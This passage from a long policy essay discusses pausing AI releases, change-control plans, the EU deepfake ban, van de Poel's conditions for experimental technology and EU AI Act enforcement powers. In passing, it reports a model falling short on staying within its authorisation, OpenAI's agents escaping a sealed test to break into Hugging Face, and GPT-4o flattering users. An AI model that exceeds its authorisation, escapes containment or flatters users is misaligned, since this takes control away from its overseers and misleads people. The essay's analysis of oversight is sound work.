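Jain described safety as involving "a trade-off", but also said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authorisation. These imply different decisions, because in a simple trade-off between persistence and obedience, a model's usefulness could make up for a good deal of unauthorised work, whereas with a bar, persistence should be promoted only once the model has met it. OpenAI acted as though there was a bar when it withheld the model. In the published remarks, Jain doesn't say how high the bar was or whether OpenAI set it before the tests, so outsiders can't tell how close the model came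 to meeting it.

It was easier to stop at this point because no customer depended on GPT-6.1 Astra yet. If OpenAI had found the same behaviour six months after release, *C* would have been much higher because businesses would have built products on the model.

### What if a competitor carries on?

OpenAI's first pause came days after Anthropic insisted its safety measures were strong enough that it didn't need to slow down. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) pointed out that this could put the two companies on different release schedules just as both prepared to sell shares to the public. A company that pauses alone may lose customers, staff and investors, and society may also be worse off if the company's rival is less careful.

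The decision rule can include this argument as part of the expected loss from pausing. Suppose a pause raises the chance that a careless rival's system becomes dominant by 2 percentage points, and that its dominance would do 500 units of harm. The expected loss from pausing is then 12 units instead of 2, which is still well below the expected harm of 30 after an alarm. If the pause raised the chance by 10 points, the expected loss would be 52, and under the rule the company should continue. The conclusion depends on the estimated increase in that chance, which nobody can measure well, and the company making the estimate has a strong interest in a high one.

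Every competitor can make the same argument equally well. Each can say that it would stop if the others were as careful, and then none of them stops. One reply is that companies should agree on common standards. According to ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Slows Down AI Training After Cybersecurity Concerns Over New Model* (2026), Altman called for "shared safety standards" across the industry but acknowledged that OpenAI was acting alone for now. By then, more than 1,000 technology workers had signed a petition asking the US government to support a coordinated slowdown.

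Acting alone can also help others. While testing its defences during the September pause, OpenAI found a serious flaw in Brotli, a data compression tool that much of the web's software uses. After OpenAI disclosed the flaw, Brotli's maintainers published corrected versions that competitors could install too. The pause also lasted only 11 days, and the risk of falling behind competitors is a much weaker objection to a pause of two weeks than to one of two years. That risk is a reason for a company to keep its pauses short, but hardly justifies refusing to pause at all.

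### When a changed system must start again

A redesigned system isn't quite the system that passed the earlier tests. Developers would put off even useful repairs if they had to return to the first simulation after every small change, but if they never had to return, they could test a cautious version and then replace it piece by piece.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) faces this problem with medical devices that use AI. Its solution is the *predetermined change control plan*, which a manufacturer submits for authorisation with the device. The plan has three parts:

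1. A description of the changes the manufacturer expects to make.
2. A protocol for developing, testing and introducing them, including the results that each change must achieve.
3. An assessment of their benefits and risks, and of how the manufacturer will control the risks.

Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new submission, provided it follows the protocol and keeps the device within its intended use. A significant change outside the plan generally requires a new submission. In effect, the FDA does part of its review in advance, by assessing the method for making changes rather than each change.

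The tax department could write a similar plan. It might authorise retraining every January on the same twenty fields, provided that the new version finds at least as much fraud on a fixed set of cases and keeps every group within the fairness limit. For other changes, it would have to return to the earliest step whose evidence no longer applies:

| Change | Where testing restarts |
|---|---|
| Yearly retraining on the same fields | The checks in the plan, then a few weeks in shadow mode |
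| Bank records as a new input | Simulation, after a fresh assessment of privacy |
| Letters go out without a civil servant's approval | A small trial, because earlier results depended on the civil servants |
| Use of the suggestions to check housing benefit | The very beginning, with new stakeholders and a new list of values |

The last change is the only one that doesn't alter the software, but it requires revisiting earlier parts of the design process than the others do. Most of the department's evidence concerned income tax, and the people affected had no say in the original design.

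Small authorised changes can also add up. Suppose each January's version is allowed to raise an honest seasonal worker's chance of a letter by up to 5 per cent over the previous version. After ten years the chance could be 63 per cent higher, although every change was within the plan. The department therefore has to compare each version with the original as well as with its predecessor. Richard and colleagues describe a way to do this for military agents, in which testers keep a frozen copy of the system they certified and periodically run a sample of current inputs through both that copy and the current system.

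The frozen copy is especially useful for agents that keep a memory, because a plan that lists only updates won't cover changes in behaviour that come from memory. Richard and colleagues therefore also suggest requiring fresh approval when behaviour changes, an idea they trace to aviation and nuclear power.

### The European ban on fake intimate images

On 2 December 2026, the European Union began to apply a ban on AI systems that create sexual or intimate images of real people without their consent. The ban, part of the first revision of the EU's AI Act, covers realistic pictures, video and audio that show an identifiable person's intimate parts or the person in sexually explicit activities (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*). A separate clause bans systems that generate child sexual abuse material. Nobody may place either kind of system on the market, put it into service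 or use it. A company that does so faces a fine of up to €35 million or 7 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

The EU law completely prohibits apps whose only purpose is to undress people in photographs. General image generators are harder to classify, because they have many harmless uses but can also produce banned pictures. Kitson (2026), in *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect*, explains that providers may not put a system on the EU market unless it has adequate technical safeguards against such material, such as ways to detect abuse. The law therefore requires providers to redesign general image generators that lack these safeguards.

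Evidence from use influenced the EU's decision to ban sexualized deepfakes. UA.News' *EU ban on sexualized deepfakes takes effect*, citing Politico, says lawmakers introduced the ban after international outrage over Grok, the chatbot on the social network X. Grok had briefly allowed users to create such images, including fake pictures of Sweden's deputy prime minister, Ebba Busch, in a bikini.

Users revealed the harm by inflicting it on people who had never agreed to take part, and the response followed public anger rather than careful monitoring with a trigger set in advance. The response also came late. An app called DeepNude had produced fake nude pictures of women in 2019, so people knew before Grok that the technology could do this.

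No one needed statistics to show that making such pictures is wrong, because a single image can violate a person's dignity and privacy. Grok added evidence that the problem could occur in a mainstream product with a very large audience, not only in obscure apps. Experience also informed the choice of remedy. Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission's executive vice-president for technology, argued that removing images after the harm is done, or disclosing that they are fake, is far from enough (as reported in Romanian in *Regulamentul UE privind inteligența artificială interzice aplicațiile de „nudificare” neconsensuală*). People can copy an image faster than anyone can delete it, and labelling it as fake doesn't stop the humiliation.

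A law passed in response to a scandal may not cover what caused it. It is unclear whether the EU's ban on non-consensual AI-generated nudes would apply to the pictures of Busch, because a picture of a politician in a bikini may show neither intimate parts nor explicit activities. The Commission has published draft guidelines on how the ban applies and invited comments until 8 January 2027, according to *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (The Brussels Times, 2026).

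Prohibition also needs monitoring. On the day the ban took effect, nine of the ten most popular "undressing" websites in the EU were still accessible, according to the German think tank Agora Digitale Transformation. One day is too short to judge a law, but the same count a year later would be a reasonable indicator of whether it works. An indicator is harder to choose for general image generators. If safeguards miss one banned image in every 100,000 pictures generated, a billion pictures will include 10,000 of them. A regulator that calls those safeguards adequate accepts that there will be some victims, but demanding zero banned images may force the provider to block a lot of legitimate work. For example, a surgeon may want to show a patient, with her consent, how she might look after breast reconstruction, but the software can't easily verify that she consented.

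## Who may test a system on the public, and who can stop it?

A regulator that tolerates one banned image in every 100,000 makes that decision for people who were never asked. Staged releases have the same problem. Patients in a drug trial normally agree to take part, but the taxpayers in the first region where the selector was used never agreed to help the department find out whether its software works.

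### An experiment by another name

Van de Poel (2015), in *An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology*, calls a technology experimental if people have too little experience of operating it to judge its benefits and risks from that experience. Google Glass was experimental by this definition, while a new bridge of a familiar design is not. A technology can also be experimental in only some of its effects. When he wrote, people had run nuclear power stations for more than fifty years, a tiny fraction of the 10,000 years for which nuclear waste may have to stay safe. A chat assistant may likewise have a long record of explaining tax forms and still be experimental in its effects on someone who confides in it for a decade.

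Such a technology will probably have consequences that nobody foresaw, even after every reasonable effort to predict them. Whoever introduces it is therefore running a social experiment. A European expert group wrote in 2007 that "we are in an unavoidably experimental state", and warned of serious ethical problems if citizens are routinely enrolled in experiments "which are not called by name".

Releasing a new technology resembles an experiment, even without laboratory method, because one group of people exposes another to unknown effects and learns from what happens. The tax department does this in its first region, whatever it calls that stage. A scientific experiment does have a hypothesis and somebody in charge, while a new product may have neither. Van de Poel accepts this difference and says that society learns from new technology mostly by trial and error.

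### Why asking everyone doesn't work

In a 1983 textbook, Mike Martin and Roland Schinzinger described engineering as social experimentation. They wanted to make these experiments acceptable through informed consent, as in medicine. Van de Poel thinks requiring consent is too strict and often impossible.

Requiring everyone's consent is too strict because many technological risks are collective. A patient can refuse a drug, but an explosion at a chemical plant can harm neighbours who never agreed to the risk. If everyone must consent, any one neighbour can block the plant, however much it would benefit the others. Suppose 100,000 people live nearby and each has an independent 1 in 10,000 chance of refusing. The chance that all of them agree is 0.9999^100,000, or about 1 in 22,000.

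The tax selector differs slightly, because the department could leave out anyone who refused. But people with hidden income would be the first to refuse, and the selector would then examine mostly honest taxpayers, so requiring consent would defeat the system's purpose.

People often cannot consent because nobody has the information they would need. Doctors running a drug trial usually know the possible effects, though not always how likely each one is, whereas some effects of an experimental technology are unknown. OpenAI could not have told users how much the April 2025 version of GPT-4o would flatter them, because it had not measured this.

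Martin and Schinzinger proposed a substitute for individual consent when nobody can identify everyone affected. Developers would publish what a rational person would need to know, and a group with similar interests would consent on everyone's behalf. Van de Poel replies that requiring the group to be unanimous would again let one person veto the test, and he doubts that a majority vote would still count as informed consent.

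### Sixteen conditions

He therefore went back to the principles behind consent. Medical ethicists commonly use four: non-maleficence (do no harm), beneficence (do good), respect for autonomy, and justice. Van de Poel took three codes for research on human beings, the Nuremberg Code, the Helsinki Declaration and the American Common Rule, and identified the principle behind each article. He then asked whether each rule still made sense for a new technology and, if it didn't, looked for another that would address the same moral concern.

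For instance, the medical codes require a favourable balance of benefits and risks. Nobody can calculate that balance when the risks are unknown, so he asks only that it be reasonable to expect some social benefit. The codes also require qualified experimenters. Dozens of people may share the running of a new technology, so he requires a clear division of responsibilities instead.

The result is sixteen conditions. The right-hand column applies some of them to the tax selector.

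| Principle | Conditions | For the tax selector |
|---|---|---|
| Non-maleficence | 1. No other reasonable way to learn about risks and benefits; 2. monitoring that addresses privacy; 3. ability and willingness to adapt or stop; 4. containment of risks; 5. deliberate scaling up; 6. flexibility, without lock-in; 7. no damage to resilience | Simulation and shadow mode come before the first letter; staff can still choose files by hand |
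| Beneficence | 8. Reasonable expectation of social benefit; 9. clear responsibilities for running, monitoring and stopping | A named official can switch the selector off |
| Autonomy | 10. Subjects are informed; 11. democratically legitimised bodies approve; 12. subjects can influence the experiment; 13. subjects can withdraw | Parliament or a council votes; taxpayers help to set the triggers |
| Justice | 14. Protection for vulnerable subjects; 15. fair distribution of hazards and benefits; 16. reversal of harm or, failing that, compensation | The department reserves money for people it wrongs |

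A few of these conditions would have made a large difference in the cases that later went wrong. Australia's Robodebt pilot fails condition 1, because a lawyer had already answered the main question in writing. A developer who publishes a model's weights can't meet condition 3, because it can't recall the copies. A tax department that has come to depend on the selector's revenue may be able but unwilling to stop it.

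Condition 11 replaces individual consent with a collective decision. This works much better for a city, which has an elected council, than for ChatGPT, whose users share no elected body.

A majority might also vote to impose the risks on a minority. Van de Poel relies on conditions 12 to 16 to prevent this. The selector can't meet condition 13, because taxpayers can't withdraw, so it makes sense to apply the other four more strictly. For example, the department could give seasonal workers a say in the triggers and compensate them without making each one sue.

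Van de Poel presents the conditions as *prima facie* obligations rather than a checklist. They bind unless a stronger moral reason overrides them, and he expects people to revise them with experience. That is sensible for a first attempt, but a minister who wants to move quickly will nearly always think he has a stronger reason. Under this framework, someone other than the minister needs to judge whether he is right.

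### Elaine Herzberg and the problem of identification

In March 2018 a self-driving test car operated by Uber killed Elaine Herzberg as she crossed a road near Tempe, Arizona. She had not joined any trial, and Uber could not have known that she would be there. In *Prototype Ethics*, a doctoral thesis on testing technology in everyday settings, Mollen (2025) uses her death to illustrate what he calls the *identification problem*. Many rules of research ethics assume that researchers know who their subjects are, which is not true on a public road.

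Earlier writers had noticed this difficulty mainly in connection with consent, but Mollen shows that it affects much more. A researcher who can't identify the people involved can't offer them a way to withdraw, give extra protection to the vulnerable among them, check whether the burden is fairly shared, or compensate those who are harmed. Van de Poel gave up individual consent partly because of this difficulty, but several of the conditions he replaced it with, including 13, 14 and 16, face it too.

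How serious the problem is depends on the system. The tax department has the name and address of everyone whose declaration the selector reads. A chatbot's developer knows its users, but not the tenants of a landlord who asks the chatbot for help with a letter. Before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, nobody would have thought of Hugging Face's customers as subjects of a test.

Mollen concludes that such experiments are impermissible unless strong enough reasons override the rules they can't follow. His own example suggests that this is too severe. Uber's software failed to recognise Herzberg as something the car might hit. The person monitoring the car was looking at a phone, Uber held its test drivers to lower standards than other companies did, and neither Uber nor the state had told the public about the tests. Uber could have fixed all of this without knowing who would cross the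 road. Developers who can't identify the people at risk can still protect everyone who might be there and set up a compensation fund that anyone may apply to.

Mollen's complaint that oversight is uneven is harder to answer. University researchers generally need approval from an ethics committee before they experiment on people, while companies and public bodies often don't. He finds nothing in the risks, setting or aims of the research that justifies this difference. He is less certain whether professional roles justify it, but points out that the difference gives people a reason to move the work to wherever the rules are weakest.

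His example is a study of Facebook users. Without asking for consent, Facebook changed how many positive or negative posts some users saw, to find out whether those users' own posts would become happier or sadder. Researchers at Cornell University then worked with the results, and the university's ethics committee decided that it had nothing to review because the data already existed. Mollen doesn't accuse the Cornell researchers of evading the rules, but others could deliberately avoid review in the same way.

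He also concedes that there is little evidence that ethics review reduces harm, so his argument better supports treating similar research alike than using any particular form of review.

Mollen also doubts that small trials of language models lead to improvements. He argues that a model isn't like a toaster, because nobody can simply redesign the part that failed, and an organisation that rents a model can't change it at all. He is right about organisations that rent models, but he overstates the difficulty for developers, as OpenAI showed when it quickly repaired the flattering version of GPT-4o.

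### Turning the conditions into procedures

Van de Poel wrote his sixteen conditions for technology in general. *Ethical procedures for responsible experimental evaluation of AI-based education interventions* (Dekker, Bredeweg and colleagues, 2025), which he co-authored, adapts them to AI in schools and reduces them to four procedures that an ethics committee could check: gradual testing, detection of risks and side effects, explanation of why the system should work, and democratic oversight.

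How strictly a committee applies them depends on how much the software does by itself, on a scale of six levels. The teacher remains in charge at the lower levels, but hands over some of the oversight to the system from level 4. Dekker and colleagues recommend gradual testing at the lower levels and would require it from level 4. The testing starts with consulting the people concerned, continues with small tests in controlled conditions, and ends with field experiments that other researchers repeat with representative groups. From level 2, the program needs a visible way for pupils and teachers to report problems. From level 4, researchers themselves have to ask about problems, because a teacher who has handed over control may not see them.

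If early tests suggest that a school is becoming dependent on the software, the ethics committee may have to pass the decision about larger trials to a public committee. This is a practical way to apply condition 11, because elected or public bodies would deal only with the cases that need them.

Dekker and colleagues' demand for explanation is more doubtful. Researchers would have to explain in advance why they expect a benefit, and good earlier results would not be enough, because a correlation can be misleading. They even say that an effect nobody can explain is not reliable. But doctors have used effective drugs for decades before anyone understood how they worked, and a school could establish with a well-run randomised trial that a program helps its pupils without knowing why. An explanation is most useful for judging whether the result will hold in a different school.

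A larger gap in the proposal is that it gives the work to ethics committees and researchers but doesn't require software companies to consult either. In *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) call for trials of AI's effects on mental health with a cautious, graduated rollout, as in medicine. They add that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents, and that better methods won't be enough unless developers have stronger reasons to use them. Legal requirements can give developers those reasons.

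### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act comes closest to putting van de Poel's conditions into law, at least for formal tests. A provider that wants to test a high-risk system in real conditions before selling it must submit a plan, limit the test's duration, protect vulnerable people and normally obtain informed consent. It must also be possible to reverse or disregard the system's decisions. If a serious incident occurs or the provider breaks the conditions, the national *market surveillance authority*, which enforces product rules, may suspend the test, end it or require changes.

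These rules require consent only for testing a system before it goes on the market. A company that releases a finished product to 1 per cent of its users learns from them in much the same way, but it needs no such consent because in law it is selling a product. The Act also exempts research and testing before release, except for tests in real-world conditions. OpenAI's agents reached Hugging Face from a test that was supposed to be sealed off from the world, so the test would probably have been exempt until they got out.

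Once a high-risk system is in use, the Act requires its provider to run *post-market monitoring*, which means collecting and reviewing experience from use to find out whether anything needs correcting. The provider must also report *serious incidents* to the authorities. As adopted in 2024, the Act generally allows up to 15 days for this, or 10 if somebody has died.

The definition of a serious incident covers death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, and lasting disruption of critical infrastructure. It also covers breaches of European law that protects fundamental rights, so unlawful discrimination can count. This improves on rules that cover only physical injury. But the word "incident" suits a single event better than a slight unfairness spread over thousands of letters, and a provider has to recognise the pattern before it can report it. Many of the slow effects of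 AI break no law, so nobody has to report them, even when civil servants have forgotten how to choose files or a woman with four employers had no way to explain her year.

A revision known as the Digital Omnibus changed the timetable in 2026. It entered into force on 27 July, only days before most of the original rules for high-risk systems would have begun to apply. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, gives these dates:

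| Rules | Apply from |
|---|---|
| Original list of prohibited practices | 2 February 2025 |
| Duties of providers of general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 |
| The Commission's power to fine those providers | 2 August 2026 |
| Chapter on monitoring, incidents and enforcement | 2 August 2026 |
| New bans on intimate images made without consent and on child sexual abuse material | 2 December 2026 |
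| Requirements for high-risk uses such as hiring, credit and public benefits | 2 December 2027 |
| Requirements for high-risk AI in products such as toys, lifts and medical devices | 2 August 2028 |

The Act's requirements for hiring, credit and similar uses would have applied from 2 August 2026 had they not been postponed, according to the National Law Review. The postponed part includes the provider's own duty to correct, disable, withdraw or recall a high-risk system that breaks the rules.

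It also contains the rules that define which systems are high-risk, so it is unclear whether the monitoring duties apply yet. Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for "high-risk AI systems"*, an entry in a database of regulation, treats the duties to monitor and report as in force since 2 August 2026 for AI in regulated products. That fits the date of the enforcement chapter. But a provider could argue that its product won't legally be high-risk until 2028. Until an authority or a court decides, cautious providers will monitor and others may wait.

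A city that introduced a system like Amsterdam's Smart Check in early 2027 would therefore not yet have to meet the high-risk requirements. The tax selector, which Umbrello and van de Poel used to introduce emergent bias, might never have to meet them. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes deciding who is eligible for public benefits but not choosing tax returns for inspection, and a recital in its preamble states that tax authorities' administrative work does not count as law enforcement.

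### How an order to stop works

For most AI systems, national market surveillance authorities can order a halt. If a system endangers health, safety or fundamental rights and breaks the Act, the authority can order the operator to correct it, withdraw it (stop supplying it) or recall it (take it back from organisations that already have it, or disable it). For high-risk systems, the authority can demand action even when the system complies with every rule. Legislators accepted the main premise of monitoring, that a system can meet every requirement and still do harm.

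The European Commission's AI Office supervises certain other systems, chiefly those whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model, as OpenAI did with ChatGPT. Since the Omnibus, it can inspect premises, order a company to explain its system and preserve its records, and appoint outside experts and auditors. It can act on its own initiative or in response to a complaint, including one from someone who never used the system.

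The European Commission oversees models themselves directly. Its *Article 91* allows it to request documents from their providers. Its *Article 93* allows it, where necessary, to request that a provider reduce a serious risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The Commission can fine a provider that refuses.

Before finding that a system breaks the rules, the AI Office must send the company its preliminary findings, and the company can respond. The company may also offer commitments, which the Office can make binding instead of continuing the case, and it can ask the Court of Justice to review the Office's decision. If it loses and still doesn't comply, it faces a fine and daily penalties of up to 5 per cent of its average daily income or turnover. For a company that takes €36.5 billion a year, or €100 million a day, the maximum penalty would be €5 million a day. If €25 million of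 its daily takings came from Europe, a month of penalties would cost it €150 million, less than the €175 million it would lose by leaving the European market for a week. The fine is the greater deterrent because for most breaches it can reach 3 per cent of yearly turnover, or about €1.1 billion for this company.

These procedures protect companies from arbitrary orders, but they take time. When a national authority asks the AI Office to take on a case, the Office has up to four months to say whether it will. By contrast, OpenAI released and reversed the GPT-4o update in five days. The general product rules on which the Act relies allow an authority to skip the usual hearing if health or safety makes the case urgent, but the authority must first know about the danger.

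Adding a practice to the list of prohibitions takes longer still, because Parliament and the Council have to change the law. The AI Office must develop an "objective and participative methodology" for assessing candidate practices, which could let affected people take part. The Omnibus took just over eight months from proposal to entry into force, with its new bans applying four months later. That was probably quick, because legislators were already revising the Act when they added the bans.

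### Promises, audits and evaluators on the premises

The United States has relied more on agreement. The voluntary accord reached at the White House in September 2026 gives no official the power to halt a release. A developer that disagrees with a finding can ignore it and accept the embarrassment, as Anthropic did when it dropped its pledge to pause.

An audit law such as Illinois's SB 315 requires developers to accept outside audits instead of letting them choose whether to invite auditors, so a developer can't keep the evidence from every outsider. But an auditor only produces a report, and unless a statute also lets somebody act on a bad one, the developer can dispute it and carry on. Auditors also usually do their work after the event, and the company they are auditing often pays them.

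Developers have also pledged to embed outside evaluators in their companies. Evaluators who work alongside the staff could see a problem while there is still time to stop, which neither auditors nor regulators are well placed to do. Their usefulness will depend on the terms. METR's inquiry into the attack on Hugging Face was short and restricted by limits that OpenAI set. Embedded evaluators would need to see whatever they asked for, publish without permission, and stay on after writing something unwelcome. A pledge guarantees none of this, because the company can change it.

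| Arrangement | Who sees the evidence | Who can order a halt | If the developer disagrees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary accord | Whoever the developer admits | The developer | It carries on, at some cost to its reputation |
| Embedded evaluators, by pledge | Outsiders, on terms the developer accepts | The developer | It carries on; the evaluators can object in public if their terms allow |
| Compulsory audit with no further powers | The auditor and the readers of the report | The developer | It disputes the report and carries on |
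| EU AI Act | The authorities, on demand | National authorities, the AI Office or the Commission | It can go to court, and risks fines if it refuses to comply |
| Driverless cars in California | The Department of Motor Vehicles | The same department | It must satisfy the department before its cars return |

### Speed and independence

Waymo's record allows a fair comparison between limits a company sets for itself and limits a regulator imposes. Waymo tightened its own limits the day one of its cars drove into deep water, while California took six days to bar Waymo's cars from freeways after they entered a closed construction zone. But after earlier failures in roadworks, Waymo had decided on its own that its cars were ready to return to freeways. After California's order, it could no longer make that decision alone.

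Suppose a developer stops 60 per cent of seriously defective releases, and a regulator would stop 50 per cent. If they judge independently and either can order a halt, together they stop 1 − 0.4 × 0.5, or 80 per cent. But if each also halts 10 per cent of sound releases by mistake, together they halt 19 per cent of those. The gain disappears if the regulator learns only what the developer chooses to report, because it can't act on defects that the developer overlooks or is slow to mention, as OpenAI was with the Medicare portal. An independent authority therefore needs its own sources, such as complaints, reports from organisations that use the system, and its own tests.

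A public body can have a stake in a system even without a commercial interest. The government that ran Robodebt wanted the money and was slow to admit a mistake. The tax department would be in the same position, since it would be the developer, the user and the public authority at once. Regulators are also biased, towards refusal, because people blame them for approving a harmful system but seldom notice when they block a useful one.

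These strengths and weaknesses suggest that either the developer or the authority should be able to stop a system at once, on fairly weak evidence, but that both should have to agree before it is restarted after a serious harm or used more widely. The developer can act quickly, which matters most in an emergency, but its commercial interest is most likely to distort its judgment about when the emergency is over. Requiring both to agree will delay sound systems, so the authority should have to answer by a fixed date and give its reasons.

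Neither of them represents the people the system is tested on. Under Van de Poel's conditions, these people should have influence, though not necessarily a veto. Amsterdam's Participation Council could only advise the city to abandon Smart Check. If it could have forced a vote among the city's elected representatives, they would have debated the project a year before the pilot began.
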